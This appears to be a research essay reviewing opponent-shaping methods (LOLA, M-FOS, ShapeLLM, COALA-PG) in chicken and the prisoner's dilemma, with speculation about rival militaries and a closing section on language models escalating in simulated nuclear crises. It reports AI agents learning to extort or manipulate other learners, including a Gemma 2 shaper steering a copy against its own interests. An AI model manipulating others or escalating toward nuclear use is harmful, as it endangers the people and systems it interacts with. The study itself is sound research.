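Garcia Segura and colleagues applied opponent shaping to language models by training copies of a small model, Gemma 2, against each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Two naive copies ended up defecting against each other, while a copy trained over several of its opponent's updates steered a naive copy into play it could exploit.

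*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) presents a method for shaping what an observer believes about the agent. It shows that LOLA and the new method are two cases of the same formula. Both add a term that multiplies how the agent's behaviour changes the opponent's internal state by how much that change affects the agent's reward. In LOLA, the internal state is the opponent's parameters. In the new method, it is the probabilities the observer assigns to the agent's possible hidden roles, which the observer updates by Bayes' rule. In games such as Avalon, where players have secret allegiances, the new method earned more reward than a standard learner and an earlier method built to deceive.

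Shaping beliefs is closer to what deterrence requires. In the version of the standoff where B moves second, A holds back if it puts the chance of retaliation above 1/11, or about 9.1 per cent. Suppose a resolute B always retaliates, a bluffing B never does, and A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B is resolute. B then takes a visible step that a resolute B would take 80 per cent of the time and a bluffing B 40 per cent. By Bayes' rule, A's estimate rises to 9.5 per cent, just enough to deter it. But a bluffing B that understands this will take the step as often as a resolute one, and once A allows for that, its estimate stays at 5 per cent after seeing the step.

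### Two sides that each expect the other to give way

The tandem game resembles a dispute in which each side decides how much pressure to apply, perhaps through patrols or troop movements. The squared term represents tension that harms both sides, and the other terms represent what each side gains from its own pressure. None of this work involved real military adversaries, so we can use the comparison to identify a possible danger but not to estimate how likely it is.

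If each side took the other's position as given, they would settle at a moderate level of tension. The danger arises when a side expects its pressure to make the other retreat, because it then discounts part of the tension it creates. When both sides do this, neither retreats, and both are worse off for pressure that gained them nothing. Making each side's decision procedure fully known to the other would help only partly. In the tandem game, perfect mutual understanding cut the loss from 0.41 to 0.20, but two riders who did not try to influence each other lost nothing.

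Neither side can safely stop shaping on its own, though. A rider that uses naive learning or LookAhead keeps losing ground to a LOLA rider. The choice of learning rule in this game is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma. In the long run, each side does better by shaping whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did it. The guarantees for SOS assume that every player uses it, so for adversaries it would work more like an arms-control agreement than a unilateral precaution.

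In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same incentive to adopt LOLA left both sides better off. One likely reason is that each agent could base its moves on what the other had done. A LOLA agent learned to answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, so it offered restraint along with the threat. A rider in the tandem game controls only one number and cannot promise to ease off if the other does. Schelling's threats also depend on a promise to hold back if the other side complies, because without it the other side has less reason to yield.

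Tension in the tandem game rises smoothly, so a player who overestimates the other side's willingness to yield loses only a fraction of a point. In the standoff game, if both sides make this mistake, each loses 10 points. An automated system could learn to make this mistake in training. If its simulated opponents were naive learners, they would have repeatedly given way to pressure, and the system would have had no reason to learn that a real adversary might not.

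## Opponent shaping in the game of chicken

LOLA did well in the iterated prisoner's dilemma because each agent could get what it wanted by rewarding the other's cooperation, and both could succeed at once. The game of chicken, on which the standoff is based, is a harder test because it has two pure equilibria, and each side prefers the one in which the other yields. A shaper gains by teaching its opponent to hold back, most simply by pressing, so two shapers cannot both succeed.

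### Teaching the other side to yield

Let p and q be the probabilities that A and B press. A's average payoff is p − q − 10pq. A naive A changes p in proportion to the slope of that payoff, which is 1 − 10q. Now suppose A uses the full version of LOLA. It expects B to take a naive step of size η, which would change q by η(1 − 10p). Putting that forecast in place of q and taking the slope again gives

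1 − 10q + 200ηp

The new term is never negative, so looking ahead can only push A towards pressing, and it pushes harder the more A already presses.

Suppose two sides start nearly level, with A pressing 10 per cent of the time and B 11 per cent. Each round, each side moves by a hundredth of its slope. A shaper sets η at 0.1, which amounts to looking ten of the other's steps ahead. If both are naive, B's small head start wins it the +1, as A's did in the earlier example of gradient learners. If only A shapes, A wins instead, and starting from 10 per cent it would beat any naive B that started below 30 per cent. If both shape, each presses more because it expects the other to press less, and within 30 rounds both press every time.

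| | B learns naively | B shapes |
|---|---|---|
| **A learns naively** | +1 for the side with the head start, −1 for the other | −1, +1 |
| **A shapes** | +1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If each side is equally likely to have the head start, two naive learners average 0 each. The table then has the same payoffs as the standoff, so choosing a learning rule is itself a standoff. Shaping is the better choice here only if the other side does not shape, whereas in the tandem game it was better whatever the other side did.

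Once both sides press all the time, a naive learner would back off because its slope is −9, but a shaper keeps pressing. A expects that if it presses, B will cut back to pressing one time in ten, which would make A's pressing worth −0.1. If A held back, it would expect B to keep pressing, which would be worth −1 to A. So each side waits for the other to retreat. This outcome requires a long look-ahead, since both would back off with η below 0.045. It also requires the sides to start roughly level. If B had started at 40 per cent, a shaping A would have given way.

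### Agents that can read each other's policies

Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, tested shaping between agents whose policies consist of four probabilities rather than a single number. Each agent can predict how its opponent will play against it. Since the opponent can predict too, the chain of predictions could run forever, so at least one time in a thousand each agent must act without predicting. The four probabilities are how often the agent predicts its opponent, how often it cooperates when it doesn't predict, how often it cooperates after predicting cooperation, and how often it cooperates after predicting defection. The agents play a single round, update their policies and play again.

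In these experiments, the prisoner's dilemma and chicken differ only in the payoff for mutual defection, which is 10 each in the prisoner's dilemma and −30 each in chicken. In both games, two cooperators get 30 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 40 and leaves the cooperator with 0. In chicken, defecting means going straight and cooperating means swerving. A collision is milder here than in the standoff, so going straight is the better choice if the other side does so less than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent in the standoff.

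Hutter ran 100 experiments of 1,000 updates at each setting, using LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), a variant that reduces its shaping near an equilibrium. The opponent learning rate η, which sets how far ahead an agent looks, ranged from 0.1 to 100 times the real learning rate.

| Learners | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Both naive | Both defect | One goes straight and the other swerves |
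| Both LOLA, intermediate η | Both cooperate, almost always at the best setting | Both swerving is the most likely outcome at some settings |
| Both SOS, intermediate η | Much the same as LOLA | No different from naive learners |
| Same method, η of 3 against 1 | Both cooperate, and neither gains from a higher η | The agent with the higher η gets close to 40 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to cooperate when they predicted that the other agent would cooperate. This policy gives the other agent a reason to cooperate and is hard to exploit, so both can adopt it. Naive learners could not sustain this arrangement even when they started close to it, and their cooperation began to decay after a few hundred updates.

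In chicken, the SOS agent with the higher η won by ceasing to predict its opponent. It moved towards going straight whatever its opponent did, and its transparent opponent saw this and swerved. Hutter compares the tactic to throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Transparency helps cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because each side can see that the other will reciprocate, but in chicken it also makes a refusal to reciprocate visible and therefore credible.

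Hutter also asked which η people should pick for their agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, a value of about 3 was close to the best choice against every opponent, and two agents using it scored nearly 30 each. In chicken, 3 was again the best choice, and agents using it exploited those with higher or lower values. But two such agents averaged only about 20, the same as two naive learners and less than the 30 they would have scored if both had swerved.

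### Collisions caused by a bad forecast

The original, simplified versions of LOLA and SOS produced the worst results. They estimate the payoff at the forecast position by extrapolating linearly from the current gradients instead of calculating it directly. With a large η, both agents went straight and received the payoff of −30. Hutter attributes this to each agent modelling its opponent as sensibly choosing to swerve.

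SOS was meant to prevent such behaviour by stopping shaping from turning an update against LookAhead's direction. But LookAhead, which only forecasts the opponent's next step, can itself lead to a collision. If both sides in the standoff always press, a LookAhead player keeps pressing when η is above 0.1, because the other side's predicted probability of pressing then falls below 10 per cent, where pressing is the better choice. The convergence guarantees for SOS do not cover this case, since they hold only for small steps.

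Willi and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of the game where each side loses 100 in a collision instead of 10. At a high look-ahead rate, simplified LOLA and SOS both crashed, while exact LOLA, higher-order LOLA and COLA all swerved. This was the only game they tested in which exact and simplified LOLA behaved differently. The payoffs were the same for both, so the difference came from the approximation in simplified LOLA, which a programmer might use to save computing time.

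The restraint deserves some caution too, because either side could gain by switching to a learning rule that goes straight. COLA also had more trouble finding consistent updates in this game at some intermediate look-ahead rates than at lower or higher ones.

### Shaping over a whole course of learning

LOLA predicts the opponent's next update. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, in which the shaper instead learns from what the opponent actually does, so it does not need to know the opponent's learning rule. M-FOS treats the opponent's whole course of learning as one long game. At each step of that game, the shaper chooses a complete policy, both sides play with their current policies, and the opponent updates. The shaper's score is its total over 100 such updates, so it can accept early losses if they lead the opponent to learn behaviour that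 benefits the shaper later.

Lu and colleagues test M-FOS on games including chicken with a collision payoff of −100, which they link to brinkmanship under the threat of mutually assured destruction. They report that M-FOS exploits naive learners almost as fully as possible, and that two M-FOS agents trained together reach socially optimal outcomes. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) similarly describes shapers exploiting naive learners and reciprocating with each other.

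The second result depends on how the two agents trained. To prepare agents to face each other, Lu and colleagues first paired them only with naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents. They used this schedule, which is based on the cognitive hierarchy, because independent training was unstable and depended heavily on where the agents started. Both agents therefore had the same training history. Two rival governments would have no reason to follow a common schedule, and each might prefer one that made its own agent more aggressive.

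### Language models as shapers

Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted M-FOS to language models in a method called ShapeLLM, which they used in the experiments with copies of Gemma 2 mentioned earlier. The copies were of the instruction-tuned version with 2 billion parameters, and they played chicken and matching pennies as well as the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a copy reads a description of the game and answers with one letter, such as S for swerve or G for go straight.

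The shaper's opponent, a naive copy, observed only the previous round and updated after every 20-round episode to raise its score in that episode. The shaper also observed a running count of each outcome, and it updated only after five episodes, to raise its total score over all five. It could therefore track how the naive copy changed between episodes and learn which of its own moves had caused the change.

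In this version of chicken, players get 2 points each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 point and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, they collide and each loses 5. The table shows average points per round after training.

| Game | Two naive copies | Shaper | Its naive opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
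| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |

The chicken baseline of 2.00 is an average over ten training runs and does not reflect mutual swerving. In each run, one copy came to dominate and got about 3 while the other got about 1, and which copy won varied from run to run. When one side was a shaper, it won every time. It cut its rate of swerving sharply early in training, and the naive copy adapted by yielding.

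In chicken, the naive copy at least made its best reply to an opponent that went straight. In the other two games, the shaper taught it to play against its own interests, and it scored less than it could have guaranteed by ignoring its opponent. Always defecting guarantees at least 1 in this prisoner's dilemma, and choosing at random guarantees an average of 0 in matching pennies.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the running count alone could explain the shaper's advantage. They gave one naive copy a count of the outcomes in the current episode, and it won 80 per cent of its runs of chicken against another naive copy. They then changed the letters that the other copy used for its two moves, which altered that copy's initial habits, and the copy with the count lost every run. A shaper facing an opponent with those same letters still scored 2.99. An arbitrary choice of labels could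 therefore decide which of two naive learners yielded, but shaping overcame that effect.

The result also held for opponents that began by swerving about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time, with the shaper scoring between 2.95 and 3.00. Its average fell to 2.77 when the prompt listed the moves in reverse order. In one of those five runs, the shaper didn't go straight often enough to learn that doing so raised its score, so both copies kept swerving.

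Every opponent in these experiments was a naive learner, so the results do not show whether two shapers playing each other would collide, take turns or hold back. The experiments also used only one small model, and each move was a single letter. Larger models might be better at shaping, or at noticing that an opponent is trying to shape them.

### The reward for refusing to adapt

If an adaptive side can be taught to yield, one defence is to stop adapting. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) points out that once an opponent stops learning, a shaper does best to stop shaping and exploit the opponent's fixed policy. In the standoff, however, a shaper cannot exploit a policy of always pressing. Its best reply is to hold back and lose 1, which gives the side that cannot learn +1. Schelling's driver gains in the same way when the other driver sees that he can no longer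 brake.

The opponent has to recognise that the policy is fixed. A naive learner will yield because it responds to the pressure it meets, but the LOLA agent in the earlier example might not. With η at 0.1, an agent already pressing more than 45 per cent of the time will end up pressing every time against an opponent that always presses, because it keeps wrongly predicting that its opponent will yield. If both sides refuse to adapt and both have settled on pressing, they collide and each lose 10 in every round.

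Some evidence suggests that a method that dominates adaptive opponents can fail badly against one that shapes its opponent's learning. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an iterated game of chicken in which a level-2 agent prevailed over an adaptive learner but clashed with LOQA, an opponent-shaping method. No fixed level of reasoning was best against every opponent, and the advantage came from working out the opponent's type.

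Applying these results to deterrence is a large extrapolation, because the learners went through hundreds of updates and could collide many times without real harm, whereas two governments cannot learn from hundreds of crises. Shaping seems more plausible in frequent, low-level encounters, such as patrols that approach each other or probes of a computer network. If one side regularly retrained its system on those encounters, the other could refuse to give way each time until the system learned to yield. A government that feared this might freeze its system's policy or remove its option to back down. That would prevent the system from learning to yield, but it would make a collision more likely if the rival had done the same. None of these experiments tested such a system, so this is a possible mechanism rather than a forecast.

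### Conditional restraint and shared signals

An agent that refuses to adapt its policy need not always press, because a fixed policy can respond to what the other side does. Suppose the standoff repeats and A normally holds back, but presses for two rounds whenever B has pressed. B gains 1 by pressing and then loses 1 in each of the next two rounds, so it does better to hold back. Tit-for-tat would be too weak here, because one round of retaliation only cancels B's gain.

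Two sides that both follow this rule never collide unless one makes a mistake. If B presses by accident, A presses in the next two rounds. Under B's rule, A's first press counts as a provocation, so B presses in the second of those rounds and they collide. To avoid this, both sides must agree on which moves count as retaliation.

Hutter offers some support for conditional restraint. When the agents played chicken repeatedly and could respond to previous moves, both swerved more often than in the single-round game with mutual prediction, across a wide range of η. This may be because players in a repeated game respond to the same history, while each transparent agent runs its own chain of predictions. But the transparent agents could also make their choices conditional, and one way to win was to stop doing so. Being able to respond to the other side is therefore not enough to sustain restraint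 if either side gains by giving up that ability.

A shared signal, like the traffic light in a correlated equilibrium, would deal more directly with the problem of two equilibria. If a fair coin that both sides can see decides who presses, each averages 0. But a player can undermine this arrangement if its opponent learns. Suppose A ignores the coin and always presses while B obeys it. They collide half the time and B averages −5.5, whereas always yielding would limit its loss to 1. A naive B will therefore learn to ignore the coin and yield, which benefits A.

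None of the experiments gave the agents a shared signal, so support for using one comes from this kind of calculation. Garcia Segura and colleagues suggest letting language models announce their intentions or negotiate before they move, which they say could strengthen shaping, weaken it or change its character.

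## Sequence-model agents that learn to cooperate by trying to extort each other

When two shapers meet in chicken, only one can get its best outcome. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, a shaper can take the larger share of the gains from cooperation and still leave its opponent better off than under mutual defection. This strategy, called extortion, makes cooperation the opponent's best reply. In some recent experiments, agents that learned to extort each other ended up cooperating.

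### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that one player can fix the relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other does. The player only has to set four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

The experiments in this section use LOLA's payoffs with 2 added to each. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. In this game, Press and Dyson's formula allows the following strategy.

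| Previous round | Extortioner's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 0.3 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The extortioner's average score is then always three times its opponent's. If the opponent always defects, both get 0. If the opponent chooses each move by tossing a coin, it gets 0.21 and the extortioner gets 0.64. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 0.43 and the extortioner 1.29. The scores still differ because the extortioner defects in two rounds out of seven. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with a ratio of one to one.

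An opponent that cares only about its own score will therefore tend to learn to cooperate. In simulations with an extortion factor of 5, Press and Dyson found that the learning opponent ended up cooperating fully every time, but they did not prove that every such learner would.

An opponent with a theory of mind can also refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope that the extortioner will offer better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. But refusal cannot win better terms if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and no longer monitors the results, so the extortioner benefits from being inflexible, like Schelling's driver who is unable to brake.

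### What happens when both sides extort

Two extortioners with fixed strategies get nothing when they play each other. If each score must be three times the other, both must be 0. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) makes this point about extortioners in general.

Learning can lead players out of mutual defection. Suppose two players using the strategy in the table are both defecting, and one tries cooperating. It loses 1 point in that round, but half the time the other cooperates in the next. Over the whole exchange, the first player earns an average of 1.25 points before both are defecting again, and the other earns 3.75. The split is unfair, but continued defection would earn the first player 0, so it has reason to cooperate more often, and so does the other. This calculation gives only the direction of the first learning step, not where the players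 will end up.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, followed the process further. They compared naive learners with opponent shapers, which they call learning-aware agents. They found three things:

1. Learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners, even if they began by almost always defecting.
2. When two agents that had learned extortion in this way then trained against each other, they became cooperative.
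3. In a mixed group of naive and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware agents learned to cooperate with each other.

In the mixed group, naive learners make extortion profitable, which draws the learning-aware agents away from constant defection. The learning-aware agents don't give in to each other's extortion during a game, which pushes them from extortion towards cooperation. When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners, the remaining agents stayed in mutual defection. They no longer saw an opponent change its strategy in response to theirs, so they didn't learn during training that reciprocity could increase their reward.

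Meulemans and colleagues use the same two pressures to explain why LOLA agents cooperate. If a LOLA agent looks only a few learning steps ahead, the opponent it models is still close to the real one, and both pressures are present. When the agents looked 20 steps ahead, only the incentive to extort remained, and both agents did badly.

### Learning to shape from noisy play

These first results used exact formulas for each player's expected payoff. In more realistic settings, an agent has to learn from the rewards it happens to receive, and its opponent may update only after a batch of games. A single action then has little effect on the opponent's update, but the update changes the opponent's play in every later game.

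Meulemans and colleagues derived a learning rule, COALA-PG, that accounts for this. If the opponent learns from B games at a time, the rule credits each action with

(reward in the rest of this game) / B + (average reward per game sequence after the opponent updates)

The rule doesn't require access to the opponent's parameters or knowledge of how it learns. M-FOS, the earlier method for shaping over a whole course of learning, doesn't divide by the batch size B, so with batches of 16 games it gives the current game 16 times too much weight relative to later ones.

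This difference decided the outcome in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a mixed group, COALA-PG agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. When the same network used the M-FOS rule, the whole group defected. The original M-FOS experiments had produced cooperation, but they used simpler strategies and exact payoffs, and their success did not carry over to noisier conditions.

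### One agent in both roles

Meulemans and colleagues kept naive learners and learning-aware agents separate. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) proposed that one agent could play both roles. Their agents are sequence models, networks that take in the whole history of a game before each move. Such an agent can adapt to its opponent within a game while its parameters stay fixed, which is called in-context learning, and training changes its parameters between games. Opponents can therefore extort the agent within a game, as they could a naive learner, and the agent can learn over many games to extort others.

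Each agent played half its training games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy was a set of five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, the same form as the original LOLA agents' strategies. Games lasted 100 rounds, and the agents had to work out from the moves alone what kind of opponent they faced.

Weis and colleagues tested two learning algorithms, A2C and their own predictive policy improvement (PPI). A2C is a standard method that makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. A PPI agent learns to predict the next action, observation and reward in a game. It uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead, then shifts its choices towards actions that do well in the simulations. PPI training started with 200,000 recorded games between random fixed strategies and went through 30 phases, with 20,000 new games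 in each.

Both algorithms led the learning agents to cooperate with each other, on average across ten training runs with different random starting points. The fixed strategies must have contributed to this indirectly, because most of them reward defection. Over a long game, always cooperating earns more than always defecting against only about 7 per cent of such strategies.

### Testing the steps separately

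To find out how cooperation arose, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process one step at a time.

| Training | PPI | A2C |
|---|---|---|
| Against fixed strategies only | Learns to find the best response during a game | Same |
| A new agent against a frozen copy of the first | The new agent extorts the copy and gets about 0.9 a round | The new agent gets about 1.25 a round |
| Two of these new agents against each other | Both become cooperative | Both move towards cooperation, but some pairs later return to defection |

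The first step is the best supported, since both algorithms produced agents that adapted during a game. In the second step, the A2C agent earned more than the 1 point a round available from mutual cooperation, but the PPI agent did not. The PPI agent took a larger share than its opponent, but from a smaller total. Weis and colleagues suggest that the frozen PPI agent may have been harder to exploit, or that A2C may have found a better way to exploit its opponent. The A2C agent's play was irregular, which they interpret as a complex adversarial strategy, so the PPI agent is the clearer example of extortion even though it earned less.

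The third step is the weakest for A2C, which had only five runs. Mutual extortion can push two agents towards cooperation without keeping them there. A2C agents cooperated reliably in the full mixture, so continued play against fixed strategies may help stabilise cooperation. The experiments did not isolate that effect.

### Why telling agents who they face brings back defection

Weis and colleagues also ran two ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see whether the result still holds. In the first, they removed the fixed strategies, so each agent trained only against another learner. With both algorithms, the agents ended up in mutual defection. This matches the earlier finding that learning-aware agents fail to cooperate without naive learners in the group.

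In the second ablation, the agents faced the same mixture of opponents with the same payoffs, but received a description of each opponent before the game. The description gave the exact probabilities of a fixed strategy, but identified a learning agent only as a learner. Both algorithms again ended in mutual defection.

The likely reason is that an agent with this information doesn't need to adapt during the game. If it is given a fixed strategy's probabilities, it can play the best response from the first move. If it is told that its opponent is a learner, it can apply what it learned from games against learners, which are the same as the games in the first ablation. The information in effect splits the mixture into two training problems, and the one that matters for cooperation has no fixed strategies.

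Without the description, an agent has to judge its opponent by its moves. An opponent that rewards cooperation looks like a fixed strategy similar to tit-for-tat, and the best response to that is to cooperate. Another learner can exploit this by rewarding cooperation just enough to get more of it. An agent can be shaped only if it responds to its opponent's behaviour, and uncertainty about the opponent makes it do so. Games from early in training fit this explanation. Two learning agents first tried to extort each other and then cooperated more as the game went on, but they defected heavily against fixed strategies that did not resemble tit-for-tat.

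Weis and colleagues tested only agents that had full information or none about what kind of opponent they faced, so it is unclear whether an agent that was 90 per cent sure it faced a learner would still cooperate.

Recognising an opponent can also help cooperation. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, used simulated evolution to train strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some developed a handshake, a pattern of moves that identifies copies of the same strategy, and the strategies best at resisting invaders used one. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that extortionate strategies can survive evolution if they can recognise each other, but otherwise evolve into less coercive ones. A handshake lets a strategy recognise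 an opponent that will behave as it does. The description in the ablation identified the opponent only as a learner, which did not guarantee that it would return cooperation.

### Larger games and language models

Meulemans and colleagues came closest to a test in a larger game with CleanUp-lite, in which two players on a small grid collect apples that grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each does better if the other does the cleaning, and either can temporarily freeze the other with a zap. COALA-PG agents that trained in a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped less often than agents trained by other methods. They also got naive learners to do more of the cleaning, although those learners still earned more than when they played agents trained by the other methods. Cooperation required a sequence of actions rather than a single choice, but the grid had only 20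 squares.

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the experiments by Weis and colleagues or run a version with language models. Several of the same Google researchers worked on both papers. The nearest evidence on language models comes from Garcia Segura and colleagues, whose shaper could also steer a naive copy towards better joint outcomes in games that favour cooperation. One was the stag hunt, in which both players do best by cooperating if each trusts the other to do so. But they paired one shaper with one naive learner, so they did not test whether mutual extortion leads to cooperation.

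Weis and colleagues expect their result to extend to large language models, which already learn in context and train on diverse material. That is plausible, but language models often receive a description of their opponent in the prompt. Such descriptions generally helped models choose well in the number-guessing games, but in Weis and colleagues' experiments similar information removed the uncertainty that cooperation depended on.

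The size of the agents' networks may also matter. Their memory held 128 numbers, and Weis and colleagues say networks this small treat a 100-round game much like an endless one. A more capable agent might take account of the final round, when defection can no longer be punished. If both agents expect defection in that round, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Nobody knows whether larger agents trained this way would act on this argument.

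The choice of training opponents is a further uncertainty. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, trained strategies against more than 170 opponents, and the trained strategies all won standard tournaments against that collection. But Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across diverse settings. The fixed strategies used by Weis and colleagues varied widely in their probabilities of cooperating, but all of them responded only to the previous round, while a real adversary might retaliate for defections much further back.

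### When a defection cannot be undone

Mistakes do little harm in these experiments. A cooperator whose opponent defects gets 2 points less than it would from mutual cooperation, in a game where 100 rounds of cooperation are worth 100 points, so it can take several rounds to find out what kind of opponent it faces. Two agents can also fail to extort each other thousands of times in training, because when both defect they lose only the gains they might have made.

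Extortion is much riskier if a defection can start a war. Suppose each defection against a cooperating opponent has a 10 per cent chance of ending the game. The extortioner in the earlier example defects in two rounds out of seven, even when its opponent always cooperates, so the game has about a 6 per cent chance of lasting 100 rounds.

If the first defection always ends the game, the incentives change. With many rounds left, a side that defects gets 2 points immediately but gives up 1 point in every later round, so it prefers to cooperate if it trusts the other side. If it expects the other side to defect, it does better to defect too, because it gets 0 instead of −1. The game resembles the surprise-attack problem. Neither side can teach the other by retaliating, because there is no next round.

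In the standoff game, two sides that began by trying to extort each other would each lose 10 whenever both pressed. Developers could include such losses in simulated training, where they are harmless, but the agents might learn something quite different from cooperation. Neither group of researchers tested this.

### Two militaries that train their systems separately

None of these experiments involved military systems, so any application to rival militaries is speculative. The main difficulty is that the agents in the full mixture trained together. Each agent played half its games against another agent that was also learning, and both adjusted over many games. Two militaries would more likely train their systems separately, against simulated versions of each other.

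Training the systems separately could stop the process at extortion, before cooperation develops. If one military trains its system to adapt to a wide range of fixed strategies, and the other trains its system against a model of the first, they reproduce the second step of the experiment, in which the adaptive agent is extorted. A military that foresaw this might make its system less responsive, but this path to cooperation requires both systems to be responsive.

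If both militaries trained systems to extort, the systems might still come to cooperate. When two PPI extortioners played each other, each drew the other towards cooperation within a single game, without further changes to their parameters. But those agents shared a design and training method, and their game lasted 100 rounds. Systems with different designs might not respond to each other's moves in the same way, and a crisis might last only five rounds.

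Each military would also have to leave its system unsure whether its opponent could learn. Intelligence agencies try to remove that uncertainty, and a system built for use against one known rival would start with little of it. Its developers would probably tell it that the rival also used an adaptive system, which is roughly what the learning agents knew in the second ablation. Withholding the information might preserve an incentive to cooperate, but it would make the system worse at the prediction task the military wanted it for.

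Evolutionary models give a further reason for caution. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that generous strategies, which forgive some defections, do well in all but the smallest populations, and two governments are about the smallest population possible. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* found that extortion does much better when the players come from separate populations. A strategy that spreads within one population increasingly meets copies of itself, and extortioners earn nothing from each other. If the two sides develop separately, an extortioner doesn't play against the copies on its own side. Rival militaries are closer to that case, since each would select its systems for how well they did against the other side.

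## Language models as rival leaders in simulated nuclear crises

AI systems trained separately by two militaries might first meet in a real crisis, where they would have many possible actions to choose from and statements to interpret. The closest experiments to this situation put language models in charge of rival states in a wargame. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a tournament of simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model had to forecast its opponent's move every turn, so the results show how well the models predicted each other as well as how far they escalated.

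Earlier wargames are now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented nations. The models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, according to OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. That year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and they chose differently when the scenario changed.

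### Thirty options and a hidden score

Payne's tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. One model led State Alpha, which had better technology and more nuclear warheads, and the other led State Beta, which had larger conventional forces. The seven scenarios included a dispute watched by wavering allies, a race for mineral deposits and a feared first strike.

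Each turn had four steps:

1. **Reflection:** the model assesses the situation, its opponent's credibility and how well the opponent seems to predict it.
2. **Forecast:** it predicts the opponent's next action.
3. **Signal:** it declares what it intends to do, and may add a conditional threat.
4. **Action:** it chooses what it will actually do, which need not match the signal.

Neither model saw the other's signal or action until both had chosen theirs, so a signal couldn't influence the opponent on the same turn. It mattered on later turns, when the opponent could compare the signals from the last five turns with the actions that followed.

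The models chose from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a score that the models did not see. These are some of them:

| Score | Option |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| 0 | Return all forces to their pre-crisis positions |
| 80 | Launch a full-scale conventional assault |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 350 | Threaten the opponent's forces with a nuclear strike |
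| 450 | Carry out a tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Carry out several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Give a final warning before a strategic strike |
| 1,000 | Attack the capital and population centres |

After each turn, the side with the higher-scoring action gained territory in proportion to the gap. A side won outright if its lead reached 5 points. Otherwise, play stopped at the scenario's deadline, or after 40 turns if there was none, and the side with more territory won.

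Actions scoring 125 or more also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going wrong and jumping one to three options up the ladder. Only the side whose action went wrong knew it was an accident.

### Apt descriptions and poor forecasts

The table gives the accuracy of the models' forecasts in ladder points. A positive bias means that opponents acted more aggressively than the model had forecast.

| Model | Average error | Bias | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
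|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

Payne presents the average errors in the main text as results from games without a deadline, but attributes them to the whole tournament in an appendix. The appendix is probably right, because it gives a count of about 650 forecasts, roughly two for each of the tournament's 329 turns.

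The uneven scale makes these averages hard to interpret. An error of 85 points could mean mistaking a diplomatic protest for a full-scale invasion, but near the top of the ladder it is smaller than the gap between some neighbouring options. GPT-5.2's average also benefits from its game against itself, in which neither side went above 125 for 40 turns. That game supplied more than a quarter of its forecasts. Payne reports no simple benchmark, such as the error from assuming that an opponent will repeat its last action, so it is unclear how much the models' reasoning improved their forecasts.

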